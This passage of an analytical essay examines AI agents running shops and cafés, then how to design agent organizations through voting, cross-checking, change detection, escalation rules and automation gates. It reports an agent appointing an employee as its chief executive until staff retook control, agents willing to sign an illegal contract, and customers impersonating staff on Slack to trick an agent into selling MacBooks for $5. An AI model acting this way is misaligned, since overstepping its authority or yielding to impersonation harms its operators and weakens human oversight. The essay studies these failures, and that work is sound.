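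A few cases are consistent with an agent failing to respond to evidence or to change. Claudius kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a refrigerator that held free cans, even after a customer pointed this out. Mona's café was still losing money seven months after it opened. The Coke Zero case is clearer, because the agent had the information and an easy remedy. We don't know what Mona tried at the café or whether anything would have worked.

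### What people did

People made several important decisions in Andon Labs' shops and undid others. The company nonetheless describes itself on Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page as building "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and Petersson says the shops have no human decision-makers.

| | Routine work | Decisions made or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Restocking, deliveries, final approval of purchases | Stopped the onion contract; took back control after Claudius declared an employee its chief executive |
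| Luna's store | Serving customers, legally employing the staff | Added price tags; prompted, reviewed and carried out the dismissal |
| Mona's café | Making and serving coffee | Ruled out cooking the eggs; told Mona to stop using colleagues' names |
| Seven agents with $300 | – | Stopped two agents and voided their invoices |

Final human approval of purchases was especially valuable. One group of customers copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. They didn't get the MacBooks because a person still had to place the order.

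The agents also depended on people to answer quickly. In one office, Andon Labs staff processed refunds by hand, and one evening they did not respond for at least half an hour while customers waited. The agent acting as chief executive described this to itself as a "nuclear" crisis and created many useless notes and tasks. Escalating to staff had worked when they were available, but the agent had no sensible plan for a delay.

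Staff who were close to the work caught errors that the agents could not detect. The baristas knew how the oven would affect an egg. Luna's employees kept the shop usable by disobeying an instruction, although BCG lists "zero resistance" as an advantage of its imagined AI-only firm. Staff needed little time and no expert knowledge to do this. An agent with no employees would have needed another way to find out that its customers wanted to see prices.

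### No human-run shop to compare

A human manager might have lost money in the same shop. New cafés and boutiques often struggle, and a person with $1,000 and 77 hours would probably not build a profitable company either. The only human benchmark for any of these trials is the 4 percent conversion rate, which presumably comes from businesses that have been running for longer than three days.

The customers were also unusual. Employees of AI companies tried to trick the vending agents several times a day in every office, which few shopkeepers experience. Such trials are good for finding weaknesses, but ordinary customers would expose those weaknesses less often.

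Andon Labs has reasons to publicize both failure and success. It studies the safety of AI agents, and PYMNTS reports that the company calls the café a test designed to expose failures, not a commercial venture. Mistakes such as stocking 6,000 napkins also make better news stories than routine orders. But in September 2026 Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to other people, so it now benefits if agents look capable of running a company. Selective reporting is less of a worry with MMM-Bench than with the anecdotes, because Andon Labs published the loss of every business in it.

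Many of the models are also out of date. Sonnet 3.7 was several generations old by late 2026, and even Luna's Sonnet 4.6 is much weaker than the models in MMM-Bench. Petersson told *Fortune* in June that the office vending machine had improved so much that "I don't actually think humans can do much better". This is his impression, and he has a stake in the answer, but it fits the profits that leading models now make in Vending-Bench 2. He also said that agents do best in simple operations, and a café with baristas, suppliers and city regulators is much harder to run than a vending machine.

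Petersson recommends that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. This would provide the human comparison that the trials lack, and it could also test how the AI handles any changes the real company faces. It would work best for decisions whose results the company can check afterward, such as a forecast of next month's orders. It would work less well for prices, because the company can't observe how customers would have responded to a price it never charged.

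## Can an organization of AI agents be designed to adapt?

Anthropic had two Claude agents run its office shop, partly so that one could keep the other in check, but both were ready to sign an illegal contract for onions. Adding agents is a safeguard only if they go wrong on different occasions, so anyone designing an organization of agents has to consider how often they will fail together.

### Five agents take a vote

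Suppose five agents vote on whether to accept each order, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, three or more are wrong on the same order only about 0.9 percent of the time.

Now suppose half of each agent's errors come from unfamiliar conditions, which arise in 5 percent of cases and defeat all five agents at once. In the other 95 percent, each agent errs independently about 5.3 percent of the time, so a majority is wrong in only 0.13 percent of them. The vote's overall error rate is then

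0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 5.1 percent,

about six times as high as with independent errors.

Adding a hundred more agents would lower the error rate only to 5.0 percent, because voting corrects only the errors that agents make separately. If the market changes and 30 percent of cases become unfamiliar, the vote will be wrong about 30 percent of the time, however many copies the firm runs. The firm also can't detect these errors from disagreement among the agents, because they all give the same wrong answer.

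### Different models, same mistakes

A firm could buy its agents from different companies, but their models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer errors but share more of the ones that remain.

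On questions about Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote did not show which one.

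Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into an equivalent number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, that number is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*). Nine models from seven families had a *φ* of 0.391, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to less than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The task was to judge how two sentences relate, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people chose. Some of these errors are therefore closer to differences of opinion, but human annotators still had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes by the same measure.

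Forecasts are closer to what a business needs from its agents. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. One of the three was GPT-4o, an older model, so the figure may not hold for current models.

The most direct measure is how often every model fails on the same question, because a vote can't recover an answer that no voter gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Some of those problems may have faulty answer keys, which would produce the same result. In a test with 79 science questions, every model failed on 10 of them when there was no list of possible answers, and on none when there was. The version without lists is closer to the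 situation of a firm whose market has changed, since the firm doesn't get a list of possible explanations.

### Agents that check one another

A checker is useless when it accepts the same false claim as the agent it is checking. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

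Suppose two agents each accept 25 percent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0.36. They will both accept the same false claim 13.0 percent of the time. Choosing a less similar checker, with a *ρ* of 0.26, lowers this to 11.1 percent. Halving both error rates while *ρ* stays at 0.36 lowers it to 5.5 percent.

Those two correlations are averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured them on 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Mixing families cut the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with a second type of classifier the share rose slightly. In the models' written answers, up to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

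*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from 37 models. Models improved more when a model from another family checked their work than when one from the same family did, and they improved least when they checked their own. The checkers worked through a full solution before judging it, and they helped most in mathematics and logic, where a wrong step is easier to find. AI checkers may therefore be good at checking a firm's accounts but much worse at checking its guesses about customers.

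Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that works without knowing the right answer. A firm can ask two agents separately whether next month's demand will exceed 500 units and whether it will be 500 or fewer. If both agents say yes to both questions, they certainly share an error. But agents that confidently choose the wrong answer will pass, and agents with consistent beliefs will rarely say yes to both questions.

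### When a team talks itself into agreement

A firm may use different agents to get different judgments, but discussion can remove those differences. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents reviewed code, job applicants and scientific papers over five rounds. In most setups, the spread of the agents' scores fell by half or more, and the agents changed their minds less with each round. In the hiring test, the researchers gave one agent biased instructions for two rounds. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after the researchers removed the instructions. Teams of coding agents cut security flaws overall by up to half, but some types of flaw became more common in the code that reviewers approved.

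Using different models within a team did not fix these problems, but other studies have had better results from mixing. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that it restored the variety of a team's ideas. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different models and roles outperformed 16 identical ones. Mixing may help a team produce alternatives more than it helps the team notice an error that all its models tend to make.

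Mixing models can also make results worse, because weaker models can outvote a strong one. On the harder of two tests, Chen found that votes among three models scored an average of 10 percentage points below the best of the three. When the models were about equally good, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. A firm should therefore choose models of similar quality that fail on different test cases. Counting suppliers is a poor substitute for comparing failures because it can overstate how different the models are, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

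To adapt, even a varied team has to listen to the one agent that has seen something new. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and only individual agents knew the decisive facts. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A firm could have agents record their evidence before any discussion and investigate a lone objection instead of outvoting it, though this would slow ordinary decisions.

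### Detecting a change

A detector compares recent conditions with a reference period and raises an alarm when they differ enough. Its owner has to trade speed against false alarms. Suppose a café's daily sales average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and then the average drops to 80. The detector raises an alarm if average sales over a block of days fall below 90. With four-day blocks, it catches the drop in the first full block 84 percent of the time, but it also gives a false alarm about every 25 days. With 16-day blocks, it catches the drop in the first full block 98 percent of the time and gives a false alarm about every two years, but the café may take more than two weeks to respond.

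Agents do not yet reliably detect change themselves. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of decisions whose results depended on a hidden rule, then changed the rule without telling them. The agents could run their own tests at any point.

| | Distinct tests run | Score for identifying the change | Score for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 64 | 67 |
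| GPT-6 Sol | 99 | 48 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 113 | 45 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23 | 10 | 35 |

Both scores are out of 100, and random decisions score zero on average. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues found in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) that agents often come across evidence of a change without working out its cause or revising their strategy.

This is a good reason to keep the detector separate from the agents. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) does this for trading, with one component that scores the state of the market and a system that uses the score to weight each agent's opinion. *Foundation Model-Driven Agentic AI for 6G* (2026), which is about mobile networks, adds a graduated response in which the system recalibrates, then retrains on recent data, then swaps the model, and falls back on simple rules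 if nothing else works. The design leaves the alarm's threshold to a future study of a real deployment. *SoK* (2026), a review of agents' stored skills, describes proactive detection as "largely absent from current systems".

A firm can also cause a change itself when it updates a model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent until it passes new tests, which is safe but stops the work. *RADE* (2026) suggests running the old and new versions on the same requests and counting how often one answers a request that the other escalates or refuses. It also suggests testing each update on fresh cases from changed conditions, because a fixed set of old cases can't show how the new model handles unfamiliar situations.

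### A budget for experiments

Some changes don't show up in ordinary records. A shop that always charges $10 can't tell from its sales that customers would now pay $14. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) argues more generally that passive observation can fail to reveal what has changed, however much data there is, so a system sometimes has to intervene to find out.

Experiments tend to look like losses, so an agent that maximizes this month's profit will keep postponing them. A fixed budget for experiments prevents that. Suppose a firm earns $100 per order and uses 5 percent of its orders to test prices that earn $90 on average. Over 10,000 orders, this costs $5,000. If the market changes once in that time, the old price might then earn $30 less per order than the best one. In that case, the experiments pay for themselves if they reveal the change at least 167 orders sooner than the firm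 would otherwise have noticed it.

A budget for experiments ensures that they happen, but not that they improve decisions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran the most experiments and made worse decisions than two models that ran fewer. An owner could require the agent to write down, before each experiment, which result would change its plan, and could reject the experiment if no result would.

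### Spare capacity and reversible actions

Agent-run firms can rent extra computing by the hour, so the reserves they need are mostly cash, stock and skilled people. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 11 models in charge of a simulated company's finances for 132 months. New funding took one to six months to arrive and depended on market conditions, so an agent that waited until cash was short could easily be too late. The company ran out of cash in 84 percent of the runs, and larger models did not reliably do better. An owner might therefore set a minimum cash reserve instead of leaving the amount to the agent.

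Computing capacity can also run short if many similar agents request it at once. In one Anthropic experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million job requests, and it accepted 117.

Reversible actions limit how much an organization loses when it is wrong. Suppose a shop can rent space for $5,000 a month on a three-year lease or for $6,500 a month with no commitment. If the shop lasts three years, the flexible contract costs $54,000 more. If it closes after eight months, the flexible contract saves $128,000. Kroger's automated warehouses were a commitment like the three-year lease, but much larger.

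Software can undo some of an agent's work. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes a system that finds where an agent started to go off course and returns to the step before. If the agent has already done something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the system calls a person instead. Undoing a change can also make the problem worse, as it did at Knight Capital.

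### Rehearsed failures

A firm can copy its agents and their records, then test how the copy responds to losing a supplier or to a change in customers' tastes. This takes computing and staff time, but it costs far less than stopping a factory for a drill. It also gives practice to the people who would have to help in a real disruption.

Rehearsal can improve the agents as well as test them. Singh and colleagues trained agents on tasks in which part of the environment had changed. The agents then adapted better to changes they had not seen, and they also improved on the unchanged tasks. This is the best evidence for any of these measures, because the researchers tested the training itself on new cases. But those agents worked at a computer terminal, where a failed command is easy to spot. Nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to companies facing problems that are harder to notice,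 such as a gradual loss of customers.

### When to call a person

An agent should hand over a decision when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of delay and review. If *p* is the chance that the agent is wrong, *L* is the cost of the error and *C* is the cost of delay and review, the rule is to escalate when

*pL* > *C*.

If an error costs $2,000, a delay $40 and a review $20, the agent should escalate whenever the probability of an error, *p*, is above 3 percent, assuming the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half, the threshold doubles to 6 percent. A firm whose reviewers have lost their skills should therefore escalate less, and it will gain less when it does.

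*p* is hard to estimate in unfamiliar conditions. An agent that puts its chance of error at 1 percent when it is really 30 percent will keep a decision with an expected loss of $600. Chen tested a similar arrangement in which a cheap model passed its low-confidence questions to a stronger one. This was 12 points more accurate than passing questions on at random at the same cost, but the advantage shrank to about 1 point as Chen added noise to the confidence measure. An alarm from a separate detector should therefore trigger escalation even when the agents' confidence is high.

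Reviewers can also run out of time. Suppose agents make 1,000 decisions a day and escalate 30, and the staff can review 60. If a change in the market raises escalations to 300 a day, the backlog grows by 240 a day. It makes more sense for the staff to look at a small sample, work out what has changed and rewrite the agents' instructions than to try to review every case. Meanwhile, the firm can stop taking the affected orders, much as an exchange's circuit breaker pauses trading.

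Staff need to handle cases regularly to stay able to do this. At $20 each, twenty practice reviews a day, some with planted errors, would cost about $100,000 a year. No study has measured how much practice is enough for people who supervise AI agents.

### Two proposals for whole organizations

*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) draws on research on human organizations. It points out that a fixed workflow is easy to monitor but hard to adapt, while a general-purpose agent is the reverse. It also recommends practices from organizations that run dangerous operations safely, such as looking for small failures and letting experts overrule their superiors in a crisis. For coding agents, this could mean running code before accepting it and having several agents examine the critical parts.

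The paper is conceptual and tests none of this. In its definition, a principle is constructive if it raises average performance over a set of tasks, so the result depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. Spare capacity, for example, would not raise the average over a set of ordinary days, but it might if the set included a few disasters.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the research lab of the bank Santander, makes a more detailed proposal that puts each role through five gates. Automation must first offer a net benefit of at least 15 percent. The role must then score below 0.70 on each of four risks (losing unwritten knowledge, losing resilience, breaking future regulations and damaging trust), and a weighted average of the four scores must be below 0.60. In the paper's invented examples, the protocol automates invoice entry but keeps people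 in charge of incident triage, which scores 0.82 for lost resilience.

The protocol also adds up decisions across a process. It gives a warning if roles covering at least 80 percent of the working time are automated, unless regulations require a person somewhere in the process. That exception is too generous, because a legally required reviewer may have neither the time nor the skill to help in a crisis.

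Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that the lab's own experts chose the weights and thresholds, and that a firm could adjust them to justify cuts it already wanted. A comparison with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet. The default settings assume that the resilience risk falls by only 0.02 a year, which would leave incident triage to humans for at least six years. That may be too slow, since Claude can already diagnose some unfamiliar failures.

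### Will competition remove the safeguards?

All these measures cost money in ordinary years, so a competitor that drops them can charge less. Anthropic expects some institutions to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper. A careful firm might lose its customers before the crisis it prepared for arrives, just as a cautious fund might have lost its investors before August 2007.

Firms in volatile markets have a selfish reason to keep some slack. Suppose the safeguards cost 4 percent of a normal year's profit and reduce the damage from a shock from 60 percent of a year's profit to 20 percent. They pay for themselves if shocks come more often than once in ten years. If the chance of a shock each year is one in four, a competitor without safeguards has a 6 percent chance of avoiding one for a decade. If it is one in thirty, the competitor has a 71 percent chance, and dropping the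 safeguards is probably the right decision.

This reply is weaker when managers' bonuses depend on annual profit, or when a long calm makes shocks look rarer than they are. Owners may also underinvest in safeguards because they can lose only what they put in, while suppliers and customers bear part of the losses from a collapse. Lenders, insurers or regulators would then have to insist on the safeguards.

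Competition will probably remove some safeguards more than others. A firm can store a spare agent for almost nothing, and rehearsing a failure costs only the computing time. Cash reserves and well-practiced reviewers cost money every month, so a firm under pressure is likely to cut those first.
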